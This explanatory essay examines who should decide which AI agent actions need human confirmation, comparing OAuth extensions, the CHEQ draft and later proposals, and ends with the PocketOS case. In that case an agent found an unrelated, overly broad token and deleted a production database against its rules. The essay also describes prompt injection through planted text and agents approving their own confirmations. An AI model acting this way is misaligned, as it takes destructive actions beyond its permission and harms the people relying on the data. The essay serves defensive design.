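# Who decides which AI agent actions need a person's confirmation and which data the agent may see

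## The parties to an agent's action and the decisions they divide

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for a person, such as booking a flight, paying a bill or deleting old files. It acts by calling APIs, which let one organisation's software use another's. Airlines, banks, cloud hosts and shops run these APIs, and some calls spend money or destroy data. Someone has to decide which calls a person must confirm first, and someone has to decide which private data, such as account numbers, the agent may not see.

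Several parties have a claim to decide which of an AI agent's actions need a person's confirmation and which data the agent may see. The resource provider is the organisation that runs the API and controls the money, data or systems behind it. The agent developer builds or configures the agent. The user gives the agent its task. Lawmakers can also make these decisions for all three, as they have for some payments.

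### How a request becomes a booking

*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), a proposed protocol for confirming agents' actions, uses the example of a traveller who wants the overnight flight from Newark to Madrid, which costs $1,200. The language model at the core of the agent can only produce text, so when the conversation settles on a flight, the model writes out a proposed call containing the operation "book", a flight number and a date. The client, which is the ordinary software the agent runs in, reads the call and sends it to the airline's API with an access token, a credential that lets the agent act for the traveller. The API checks the token, makes the booking and returns a result. The client adds that result to the model's input, and the model writes a message to the traveller about her new ticket.

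So either of two ordinary programs can stop the model's proposed call before it reaches the ticket. The client can withhold the call, or the API can reject it.

The proposal may well be wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a scenario in which a user and an agent discuss at length whether to fly business or coach. The user finally writes "go ahead and book it", and the agent books business class, which the user does not want and cannot afford. No component fails in the usual sense. The call is well formed, the client passes it on correctly, and the airline sells an available seat.

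The parties are not always separate organisations. Rosenberg and Jennings (2026), in *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, distinguish several arrangements. A travel site that runs its own agent on its own booking system is both developer and resource provider. The same site may call a partner airline's API with its own credential, in which case the traveller has granted nothing directly to the airline's API. In another arrangement, the traveller has an account with the airline and authorises the agent to use it. The $1,200 booking is easiest to follow in this last arrangement because the user, developer and provider are separate.

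### What consent to a scope covers

The traveller authorises the agent through OAuth, a widely deployed standard for giving one program limited access to an account held elsewhere. Without it, as Hardt (2012) explains in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, she would have to give the agent her airline password, and with it full access to her account. Under OAuth, the agent sends her to an authorization server, which the airline runs or trusts. She logs in there, sees what access the agent requests, and accepts or refuses. If she accepts, the server issues an access token with a limited lifetime and a scope, the set of operations that the token permits. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the agent can use to obtain new access tokens after the first one expires, so a single consent can last a long time.

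The provider defines the scopes, so a user can grant only the permissions that the provider has separated. Rosenberg and Jennings imagine a traveller who wants her agent to change reservations but never delete them. She can set this limit only if the airline offers a scope that allows changes but not deletions.

Even a narrow scope describes a kind of operation, not a particular instance. A traveller who grants "book flights" in March has not seen the flight the agent will pick in August, or its price. The token that lets the agent book the right coach seat would also let it book a business seat on the wrong day. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, illustrates this limit with a payment. A scope can express read access to a profile but not a transfer of 45 euros to Merchant A. Their extension to OAuth adds a structured field for such details, so that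 the user can consent to one amount and one payee and the servers can enforce both. Providers have to add support one API at a time, because each API needs its own definition of what the fields mean.

The airline cannot tell a booking that the traveller wants from one that the model got wrong, because both arrive with the same valid token. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. In its design, the API answers a sensitive request with a signed description of the exact transaction, and the agent cannot proceed until an authorization server has obtained approval for that transaction and issued a matching token. Like both of the Rosenberg documents, it is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the internet's technical standards. None of the three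 has the status of a standard.

### Confirmation inside and outside the model's reach

The simplest way to get approval for one booking is to have the agent ask in the chat. This is called in-band confirmation because the question and the answer both pass through the model. The model writes the question, interprets the reply and writes the call that follows, and it can make an error at any of these steps. The agent may ask about the coach fare and then book business class. It may treat "go ahead" as a yes to a question that the traveller thought was still open. It may also skip the question, because the instruction to ask first is only part of the model's input and the model may not follow it.

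Deliberate attacks make this worse. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. A hotel review could contain a hidden line saying that the user has already agreed to the upgrade. How often such attacks work depends heavily on the model and its set-up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three recent Claude models running with Anthropic's automatic checker. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review switched on and 19.03% with full access. The ranking deserves some caution because Anthropic was publishing figures about a competitor and the test left out the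 safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions. For an airline, the variation between agents matters more than their ranking, because the airline does not choose which agent calls it.

Out-of-band confirmation uses a channel that the model can neither read nor write. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a July IETF draft that a working group has since adopted. The agent triggers a request, and the user receives a push notification in an authenticator app on her phone, where she approves or denies the operation. A model that has misread the conversation, or is following an attacker's text, cannot answer the notification for her. Kasselman and colleagues concede that the existing protocol for such notifications fits poorly when the need to ask arises mid-task.

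A separate channel helps only if the model also has no control over the description in it. If the model wrote the notification, the traveller could approve "coach, $400" while the pending call read "business, $1,200". Rosomakho and colleagues therefore forbid the agent to replace the API's signed description with its own. Rosenberg and Jennings want program code to show the user the exact values that will go into the call, under names a layman can understand, and claim that this gives a "100% guarantee" that the system does what the user wants. That claim is too strong, because the code can guarantee that the booking matches what the screen showed but not that the traveller read it.

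A dialog box drawn by the client falls in between. If ordinary code fills it in from the actual call, and the model cannot press the button, it protects the traveller from the model about as well as the phone does. But the airline cannot see it, and Rosomakho and colleagues note that such local confirmations do not necessarily leave evidence that the API can check. The IETF draft tells agents not to treat them as sufficient authorization on their own.

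### Four questions about one call

Discussions of "human oversight" of agents tend to run together four matters that different parties can hold.

To classify is to decide that an operation is sensitive, meaning that a person must confirm it, or that a piece of data is private. The airline could classify every booking as sensitive, the developer could do the same for every purchase, or the traveller could set her own limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs each call past Anthropic's own automatic classifier, regardless of how the owner of the system being called views it. Rosenberg and Jennings's claim that only the API's owner can decide which calls need confirmation is therefore wrong as a description of current practice.

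The party that enforces confirmation is the one that can stop a call until the required approval exists. An airline that labels its booking operation "confirm first" but accepts any valid token has classified the operation without enforcing confirmation, which then depends on the client honouring the label. A client that honours it can stop only the calls that go through it, so a different program with a token for the same account can book without that check.

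The user usually approves an agent's action, but the person who gave the task may lack the authority to do so. Rosomakho and colleagues list managers, administrators and the owners of the data among the possible approvers. If the traveller is flying on her employer's account, her manager may be the right person to ask.

If the agent buys the wrong ticket, the traveller, the airline, the developer or a card company has to bear the $1,200 loss. Who bears it affects the other three questions, because a party that decides which actions need confirmation but never pays for mistakes has little reason to decide well. It may ask for confirmation too seldom, to avoid interrupting the user, or too often, if every recorded "yes" moves the blame to the user.

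### When a question is worth its cost

Every confirmation costs something, if only a moment's attention, and so a person should not have to confirm everything. A simple rule is to ask when the chance of error multiplied by the loss exceeds the cost of asking:

p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the proposed call is wrong, L is the loss if a wrong call goes through, and c is the cost of interrupting the person. The figures below are illustrative and assume an error rate of 0.5% and a cost of 50 cents per question.

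| Proposed call | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable flight | $1,200 | $6.00 | Yes |
| Same flight, cancellable for a $50 fee | $50 | $0.25 | No |
| Small purchase | $20 | $0.10 | No |

With these numbers, the threshold is a loss of $100. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead counts purchases as irreversible actions, which in its scheme always warrant approval. The guide also considers an action's effect on other people, its cost, its novelty and the agent's confidence. A programmer can write a rule by category without estimating anything, but the agent then has to ask about every purchase, even one of $20.

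The 50 cents understates the burden of asking, because answering questions tires people. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for companies that build agents on Amazon's cloud, warns that sending every action to a human reviewer produces rubber-stamp approvals. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

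The rule must therefore include d, the chance that the person notices the error when asked. Asking prevents only p × d × L of expected loss. At a detection rate of 13.6%, asking about the $1,200 flight saves about 82 cents and is still worthwhile. At 5%, it saves 30 cents, which is less than asking costs. A traveller who has clicked through fifty trivial prompts that morning gets almost no protection from an important one.

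These detection rates may not hold for air travel. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the result to justify asking its users for approval less often. Those users do read some dialogs, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code asks them to approve. A notification showing a date and a $1,200 price may be closer to a plan than to a shell command, though the study didn't measure this.

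A well-placed question can also save the user time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou et al., 2025) examined multi-step tasks, where an early mistake can force the user to start again. It used a model of the time users spend confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing work to choose when the agent should stop for a check. In a study with 48 participants, this cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single confirmation at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. For the flight, that would favour asking the user to check the dates before the agent also books the hotel.

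*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an agent can either search for missing information itself or ask a person. In its worked example, the agent asks immediately when the fee for submitting a question is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches when the fee is 8, and after six when it is 60. The number of failed searches before the agent asks rises with the value of the person's attention, so a single setting for all users will be wrong for many of them.

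### Who knows the numbers

The terms of the rule are hard to fill in because the knowledge lies with different parties.

The agent developer knows most about p, because it can test the agent before release and compare thousands of bookings with what users asked for. The airline sees only the calls, and the traveller sees only her own bookings. If a question costs 50 cents, asking about the $1,200 flight stops being worthwhile once p falls below one in 2,400. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for this measurement. AWS advises against basing the risk classification on a language model that has read the same untrusted content as the request, since an attacker's text could lead it to mark a dangerous call as harmless. AWS says fixed rules should determine the final classification.

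The resource provider knows best whether an action can be reversed. The airline knows whether this fare allows cancellation and what the fee is, and that fact alone lowered the flight's expected loss from $6 to 25 cents. A developer whose agent deals with hundreds of airlines would have to learn each one's fare rules, or assume that no booking can be cancelled and ask for confirmation every time.

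The remaining decisions belong to the user. The table sets the loss at the ticket price of $1,200, which is a nuisance to some travellers and a month's rent to others. An interruption that costs a user 50 cents at her desk costs her more in a meeting or while she is driving. A traveller going to her sister's wedding stands to lose far more than the fare if the agent picks the wrong Saturday, and neither the airline nor the developer can know about the wedding unless she tells them.

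## CHEQ: a proposal that the resource provider decides

CHEQ (Confirmation with Human in the Loop Exchange of Quotations), the proposal behind the $1,200 booking from Newark to Madrid, puts the resource provider in charge of confirmation. An airline, for example, knows its own fare rules and can refuse any call to its API. When an agent makes a sensitive call, the provider holds it until a signed approval arrives by a route that bypasses the agent's model.

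Rosenberg and colleagues submitted CHEQ to the IETF in July 2025 and revised it that October. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months unless renewed, and CHEQ lapsed on 22 April 2026. The IETF lists it as an individual submission without the backing of a working group. The draft reports no implementation or trial with users.

### From the agent's call to the ticket

CHEQ adds a confirmation server to the usual parties. This server shows the traveller the pending booking, takes her answer and signs a record of that answer. She needs an account on the server, and the airline has to trust it. In the October version, Rosenberg and colleagues describe the booking roughly as follows.

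1. The traveller asks for a flight. The model writes out a call, and the client sends it to the airline's API with an access token.
2. The API recognises that an agent is calling and finds that its policy requires confirmation. It makes no booking yet. It answers with the HTTP status 202, "Accepted", which tells a program that the server has taken in a request but not finished with it. The answer contains three web addresses, or URIs.
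3. The confirmation URI leads to the confirmation server, the resource URI to this one pending transaction, and the result URI to the place where the agent can later collect the outcome. The client keeps the result URI and passes the set to the traveller's browser.
4. The browser opens the confirmation server and gives it the resource URI. The traveller logs in if she has not done so already.
5. The confirmation server uses the resource URI to fetch a description of the booking from the airline. This description is the CHEQ object. The airline signs it so that nobody can alter it on the way.
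6. The traveller reads the description and accepts or rejects it. If she accepts, the confirmation server adds its own signature and returns the object to the airline.
7. The agent, which has been checking the result URI, receives the outcome, and the model tells the traveller that she has a ticket.

The sample object contains the flight number, a plain description ("The overnight flight from EWR to MAD"), the date and the price. The flight number and date are the actual values in the call. The airline supplies the price, so the model cannot substitute a lower one.

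Yet the sample omits the cabin class, even though CHEQ's example of a mistake is an agent that books business class for someone who wanted coach. Only the price would reveal that mistake. The flight numbers also differ, since the model's request is for UA1234 and the object lists UA23. That is surely a drafting slip, but if a real system made the same error, only the traveller could catch it, and she can check only the fields that the airline chose to show her.

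The approval travels between the browser, the confirmation server and the airline, so the model normally cannot reach it. Rosenberg and colleagues rely on the login to confirm the user's identity and do not try to verify that she is human. An agent that can operate a browser where the traveller is already logged in could therefore press the button itself.

CHEQ's version for voice assistants is weaker still. A voice gateway fetches the object, reads it aloud, listens for a yes and posts the approval. The gateway may run in the same place as the agent. Whether the model can interfere then depends on how the developer built the gateway, which the airline cannot inspect.

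### What the authors left undefined

The confirmation server's signature is meant to prove that the traveller agreed, but its format and the way to combine it with the airline's signature are both marked "TBD". The October revision has a chapter for the detailed specification, but its sections on the three URIs, the CHEQ object and the protocol itself contain only notes that the details are still to come. The revision has no chapter on security. Two companies working from this text would be unlikely to build compatible systems.

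Some of the gaps affect how much control the traveller has. Rosenberg and colleagues require protection against an agent that reuses an old confirmation, but their sample object has no serial number, no expiry time and nothing to identify the traveller. The resource URI is supposed to point to one transaction, which helps, but they don't explain how the airline should check that an approval belongs to that transaction. They also set no time limit for the answer. If the traveller is asleep when the question arrives, the airline must either hold the seat and fare until morning or sell her something other than what she approved.

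Another weakness is that the agent passes the confirmation server's address to the browser. An agent controlled by an attacker could replace it with the address of a fake login page and collect the traveller's password. A notification in the airline's own app would avoid this because the agent would have no address to replace.

HTTP classes status code 202 as a success, so a client written without CHEQ in mind might treat the response as a completed booking. The model would then wrongly tell the traveller that she has a ticket.

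### Who writes the policy and runs the confirmation server

CHEQ requires the airline's server to have a policy before the call arrives. The airline can write the policy, or the user can set it on the airline's website. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine a page with radio buttons where a traveller can require confirmation for flights over $100.

Even when the traveller sets the policy, she chooses among options the airline designed. If the page offers only price limits, she cannot ask to confirm every non-refundable fare. She also has to repeat the choice at every other airline, shop and bank her agent uses.

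A price limit is a crude test of how much the traveller could lose. Under a $100 limit, she has to confirm a $1,200 flight that she could cancel for $50. The airline already knows how much of each fare it would refund, so it could easily write a better rule and ask for confirmation only when the non-refundable part exceeds $100.

The confirmation server can belong to the airline, which the authors expect to be common, or to someone else. They require CHEQ to support independent servers and call this "a potentially controversial requirement". They suggest something like Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites, as a model. With an independent server, a user could confirm all her agents' actions in one place, with one record of what she approved, through an organisation she has chosen to trust.

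An independent confirmation server helps the traveller most in a dispute. If the airline runs the server, it signs both the description of the booking and the record of her consent, so the record is only the airline's own claim that she consented. An independent server would make it harder for the airline to claim a confirmation that never took place. It would not correct a misleading description, because the airline still supplies the text she reads.

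An independent server is a risk for the provider. The airline would have to accept another organisation's assurance that the right person had agreed, and a break-in there could expose customers of many providers at once. The server's operator would also see every purchase it helped to confirm. CHEQ allows a provider to refuse an independent server, because the choice of server is a setting that either the user or the provider's administrators can control.

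Rosenberg and colleagues do not say who should pay for a wrong booking, but they require the provider to have evidence of consent that the user cannot later deny. A traveller who confirms a booking without reading the words "$1200 USD" would therefore find it harder to get her money back than one whom the airline never asked to confirm.

### Whether only the API's owner can decide

In their July 2026 framework draft, Rosenberg and Jennings write that the choice of which APIs require confirmation "can only be made by the API owner". Agent developers already make such choices, but API owners could still be the only ones competent to make them.

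The framework gives the owner less power than CHEQ does. The owner only marks the operations that need confirmation, and the agent's own code asks the user, so a badly built agent can ignore the marking. Rosenberg and Jennings discuss this problem for agents that call other agents, and they ask for cryptographic proof because the agent being called cannot tell whether a relayed "yes" came from the user or was made up by the calling agent's model. An airline has the same difficulty with any agent that reports its user's consent.

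The argument for letting the resource provider decide starts with side effects. Rosenberg and Jennings separate calls that only read data from those that create, change or delete something. Looking up a flight to York when the user meant New York is annoying, but booking it costs the user money. The airline knows what each of its operations does, but an outsider can't always tell from the name. "Change reservation" might move a passenger to a later flight for free, or it might cancel the old ticket and charge for a new one.

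The owner can also refuse every client. Its check covers all agents, including future ones from companies the airline has never dealt with, while a developer's confirmation dialog covers only that developer's own agent.

Neither argument supports leaving the decision only to the provider. The airline can publish what it knows about side effects so that developers and users can apply their own rules. It can also set a minimum by refusing calls, and a developer can still add more confirmation questions. CHEQ, which Rosenberg and Jennings wrote with White, itself lets the user set the policy on the provider's site.

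The owner also lacks much of the relevant information. An $80 flight on the wrong Saturday falls under the $100 limit, even if it would make the traveller miss her sister's wedding. If she tells her agent to book with the cheaper of two airlines and it mistakenly books with both, each airline sees one ordinary sale. An agent could also make an unwanted $90 purchase at each of ten shops without triggering any shop's $100 limit. All the calls pass through the client, so it is the natural place to detect that the user has spent $900.

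An owner may also use its power for its own benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wrong booking costs the airline $100 in complaints and goodwill refunds, that it earns $60 on each sale, and that one traveller in a hundred gives up when asked to confirm. With an error rate of 0.5% and a 13.6% chance that the traveller notices a mistake, each question saves the airline about 7 cents and costs it 60 cents, so the airline would do better not to ask. The traveller would want the question, because on a non-refundable $1,200 ticket it prevents 82 cents of expected loss in return for 50 cents' worth of attention.

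Other providers have reason to ask for confirmation too often. An airline that prefers to sell through its own app can make bookings by outside agents tedious, and a company that fears disputes can collect a recorded "yes" for everything. Bertocci and Campbell (2023) warn of this danger in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, which lets an API demand that the user log in again. They write that a malicious provider might abuse its ability to trigger such prompts, and that providers could set requirements that users find impossible to meet.

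When one provider asks for confirmation too often, people tire of prompts and stop reading them, including those from other providers. Each provider controls only its own prompts, so none can limit the total. This is a serious objection to letting providers alone decide which actions need confirmation, even if they all act in good faith.

The claim is easier to defend if the provider sets only the minimum confirmation required. The provider is well placed to require confirmation for actions it knows are costly or irreversible, and to enforce this on every client. It has much weaker grounds for deciding that no further confirmation is needed.

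### How an API can recognise an agent

CHEQ applies only to calls that the provider recognises as coming from an agent. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest checking the client ID, the IP address or the service account, and they expect signed bot requests to be a more robust method in future.

A client ID identifies a program that has registered to obtain access tokens. It works well if the developer has registered the agent separately. It works less well for a travel app with both a search form and a chat assistant, because the app may use one ID for flights the traveller picked herself and flights the model proposed.

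An IP address can identify an agent that runs on a known company's servers, but not one that runs on the traveller's laptop, because that agent uses the same home IP address as her browser.

A service account belongs to a business partner, such as a travel site, not an individual traveller. The airline can use it to identify which site is calling, but not to tell whether a person or a model chose the flight. CHEQ also assumes that the airline knows the user and that she can log in to the confirmation server, but if the travel site books everything under its own account, the airline may have nobody to ask for confirmation.

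With signed requests, the operator of an automated program attaches a cryptographic signature to each request the program sends. The airline can then verify who runs the program, which is more reliable than guessing from an address. But this method only identifies operators that choose to sign.

Rosenberg and colleagues provide no fallback for an agent that the API fails to recognise. As they describe the rule, the API requests confirmation when the policy covers the call and the caller is an agent. An unrecognised agent with a valid token can therefore buy the ticket without confirmation.

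This rewards developers for disguising their agents, because only agents that identify themselves are interrupted. The airline could remove that incentive by requiring confirmation for every API booking over the limit. But a company's travel system that books overnight, with no person present to confirm, would then fail unless the airline exempted it. The airline would only have to recognise the callers it had decided to trust, and those callers have good reason to identify themselves.

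### Standards that already let an API demand fresh approval

OAuth, the system that issues access tokens, has extensions that do much of this without checking whether the caller is an agent. They let the API examine what the user did to obtain the token.

Step-up authentication, the standard by Bertocci and Campbell, lets an API require a stronger or more recent login. The API rejects the call with an error that specifies the requirement, for example a login within the last five seconds. The client sends the user to the authorization server, obtains a new token and repeats the call. The token records how and when the user logged in. Renewing the token does not reset the login time, so an agent cannot present an old login as a recent one.

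The provider decides when to require a stronger login. Bertocci and Campbell describe a shop whose API requires one for purchases above a threshold, which the API calculates in a way the authorization server cannot see. A provider could easily apply CHEQ's $100 rule this way. But a login shows that the traveller is present, not that she agrees to a particular booking. The login page doesn't have to mention Madrid or the $1,200. Until the login becomes too old, the agent could use the token for any booking that the token's scope allows.

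Rich Authorization Requests, the extension by Lodderstedt and colleagues, tie the approval to one amount and one payee. On the authorization server's page, the user can choose which account to pay from, so the client does not have to name it in the request.

Here the agent has to begin the process. It must know in advance that the payment needs specific approval and describe the payment in the format the bank expects. Lodderstedt and colleagues define no reply that lets the API reject a call and state what the user has to approve. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), an Internet-Draft by a bank employee, proposes one. It lets the API refuse a call and return the exact details that the client should take to the authorization server. The draft dates from June 2026 and is valid until 16 December. It also includes an optional hint that helps a client find an earlier token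 with equivalent details, so a bank that wants a separate approval for each payment has to issue single-use tokens.

Both methods usually send the user through a browser, which is inconvenient if her agent is working while she is out. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) reaches her on another device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the device on which the user deals with a service from the device on which she logs in and consents. The second device is typically her phone. Janssen's *CIBA (Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication)*, the documentation for an authorization server that supports the method, gives a call-centre terminal, a kiosk and a smart TV as examples of the first. An AI agent can take the place of the kiosk.

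The client starts a CIBA request. The API cannot start one directly, but it can refuse the client's call until the client obtains a suitable token.

| Method | Who prompts the request for approval | What the user is asked | What the API can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHEQ | The provider's API | To confirm the action as the provider describes it | A signature on that description |
| Step-up authentication | The provider's API | To log in again | How and when she logged in |
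| Rich Authorization Requests | The client | To approve the transaction as the client describes it | Whether the call matches the approved details |
| CIBA | The client | To log in and consent on her own device | The token issued after she consents |

An airline's API could refuse the $1,200 booking and return its exact details, as Zehavi proposes. The agent could then put those details into a CIBA request, which Lodderstedt and colleagues expressly allow. The traveller would see the flight and the price on her phone, and the agent would repeat the call with the new token. If the agent had altered the details before passing them on, the token would not match what the API required, so the airline could refuse it.

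That combination comes close to CHEQ with far less to invent. Step-up authentication and Rich Authorization Requests are on the IETF's standards track, and CIBA has been a final specification since 2021. CHEQ would add a signed consent record that other systems can verify and a confirmation server that the user may choose. An airline that cares mainly about stopping unwanted bookings could do without both.

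### Later proposals for human approval

Rosenberg and Jennings, two of CHEQ's authors, have not renewed CHEQ but have continued to work on the problem. Their framework draft, valid until 5 January 2027, still calls for new protocol mechanisms for confirmations but does not cite CHEQ. Other writers have submitted competing designs, all as individual drafts, that give the decision to different parties.

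*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), a design from Alibaba and Cisco, has the agent propose the rule. In its example, a shopper asks for "something cheap". The agent turns this into a rule that allows transactions of up to $50, the shopper approves it on the authorization server's page, and the shop's API enforces it. The token includes a signed record of the words she saw. Approving the rule spares her from confirming each item and shows her how the agent interpreted "cheap". But the sample rule limits each transaction, not the total, so twenty purchases of $49 would all comply. The March 2026 version expired on 17 September.

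For larger sums, *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) requires named approvers to sign the exact action with keys that the operator of the approval system does not hold. In its example, a $2.4 million wire transfer needs two approvals within fifteen minutes. Whoever initiates the transfer cannot approve it, and each approval works only once. The draft specifies several things that CHEQ lacks, including an expiry time and a unique number for every approval. Schrock prefers that the system executing the payment check the signatures first, and he classes checks made only by intermediate software as weaker. The draft comes from a company named after the protocol, which has an interest in its adoption, and expires on 7 January 2027.

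*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) assigns enforcement to a controller in the system where the agent runs. When a rule requires human judgment, the controller suspends the agent's actions until a designated person answers or a time limit expires. The controller can also monitor how well that person is coping. In one scenario with invented numbers, a purchasing agent sends a manager 47 requests in 90 minutes. By the fortieth approval, the manager's response time has fallen from 45 seconds to under three, so the controller blocks further approvals for half an hour. This safeguard addresses the problem that no single provider can see how many questions a person has already answered.

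Sato's latest version is dated 5 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027. He claims that neither the agent nor the application can bypass the controller. That can be true only of agents that run under a controller, so it doesn't protect an airline that receives a call from any other agent. He also mistakenly describes confirmation under CHEQ as "agent-elected". Under CHEQ, if the airline has recognised the caller as an agent, it withholds the booking whether or not the agent chooses to ask for confirmation.

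## The PocketOS deletion: an API that asked no one

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent made the deletion through the API of Railway, which rents servers and databases to other companies, and the API carried out the call immediately. Like the airline in CHEQ, Railway could have held such a dangerous call until the customer approved it.

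The two main accounts come from parties with something to defend. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave the customer's side the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, blaming his suppliers. Abdelwahab replied for Railway a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

### The deletion and the recovery

PocketOS used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, the agent was working in staging, a separate set-up for testing, when it found a credential that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the disk on which a database keeps its data. The agent searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway's API one request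 containing the token, the operation "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID. The volume held the production data, which customers were using. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Abdelwahab agrees with Crane that the agent found a token on the user's machine and deleted a production volume that nobody had told it to delete. Their accounts differ on what happened to the backups. Crane writes that Railway stored them on the same volume, and he quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. He doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

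On Saturday morning, rental firms that used PocketOS had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his customers rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He wrote that, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data" back. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover data from the most recent months, but its account closely follows Crane's first post and probably describes the situation before the 27th. Nobody outside the two companies seems to have verified that the recovery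 was complete.

### Instructions, client, customer and token

The model had instructions against this sort of action. Crane's project rules prohibited guessing, and the agent quoted another rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the second rule, read literally, did not cover a web request to a hosting company. A better-worded rule might have helped, but the model might not have followed that either.

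When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. He calls this a confession. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, rightly objected that it is weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible answer that may not describe what led to the action. The log of the Cursor session is better evidence. *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, a post on the software company ServiceNow's forum, reports that Crane later went through the log on camera, and that the agent found the keys and accessed production on its own.

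Cursor was the client, so it could have withheld the request. Crane quotes its documentation as promising guardrails that "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that might destroy a production environment. It is unclear why they did not stop this request. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, and Crane does not say which approval settings he was using. The form of the request may have contributed. Railway's API uses GraphQL, a query language, and all requests go to the same web address. Only the text inside the request distinguishes looking up a project's name from deleting a disk, so a filter for well-known destructive commands could miss the deletion. But the text did contain the word "volumeDelete", which would have been a good reason for a client that checked it to require confirmation.

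PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read. An agent working on staging had no need to see the token, but nobody had marked it as private. Crane says he would never have stored it there if he had known what it could do. He had also relied on backups that, according to Railway's documentation, would be deleted along with the volume. Many Hacker News commenters put most of the blame on him for this. A daily copy with another company would have reduced the loss from three months of records to one day.

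The token was far too broad for its purpose. Railway's *Public API* lists account tokens, which cover everything the user can reach, workspace tokens, which cover one workspace, and project tokens, which cover one environment (such as staging) in one project. PocketOS had an account token. Because the other two types cover less, Crane overstates the problem by claiming that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited power. The complaint is still partly right, because none of the three types is limited to a task such as editing domains. To manage the domains of its live service, PocketOS would have needed a token for the production environment, which also contained the database. Even a project token would have stopped the agent only if Railway barred such tokens from deleting volumes.

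Customers had also found the narrower tokens hard to use. About two years earlier, a customer called pascal asked on Railway's support forum (*API key with restricted scope?*) for a key limited to one project. His project token did not work, and staff told him to use an account token instead. He eventually found that project tokens had to go in a different part of the request, which the documentation did not mention. In January, three months before the deletion, Railway (2026) wrote that users had to create tokens by hand and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions". Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

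### A safety net in the dashboard only

Railway already knew that customers delete volumes by mistake. Until August 2025, these deletions were final. Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025) then announced that customers could restore a deleted volume with one click within 48 hours. It said people make this mistake by, for example, moving too fast or selecting the wrong environment. If the agent's explanation is correct, it selected the wrong environment eight months later.

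Railway had recognised deletion as risky, but the 48-hour period applied only to deletions in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their servers. A deletion through the API took effect immediately and could not be undone.

Abdelwahab explains that the API had always run any operation a program called with a valid token. Companies rely on this for automated scripts that test new code, install it and remove whatever is no longer needed, usually with nobody watching. A programmer decides in advance what such a script will delete, whereas an agent decides as it goes along. Railway treated the agent's request as it would have treated a script's.

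### Whether a confirmation would have stopped the agent

Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself. His examples were typing the volume's name and approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name does not meet that condition, because an agent can do it, and email approval meets it only if the agent has no access to the mailbox.

On Hacker News, the user whartung argued that if the API had replied "Are you sure?", the agent would have said yes. Splitting the deletion into two calls would not have helped either, because the agent would have looked up the second call and made it. Another user, easton, pointed to a setting on some Amazon cloud services that blocks deletion until a program switches it off with a separate request. That protects against a careless script, but an agent whose token can change the setting can switch it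 off with one more call.

This objection is right about enforcement, since the agent would have received the confirmation request and could have approved it itself. But the reply could still have given the agent new information. A user called falcor84 described building APIs that respond to a dangerous request with a list of everything it would affect and a code valid only for that change. If Railway's API had returned a warning that the volume held a production database, the warning would have contradicted the guess that the agent later described. The agent might have stopped, or it might have sent back the code. Nobody has tested this on the PocketOS case, and a database's safety shouldn't depend on whether the agent stops.

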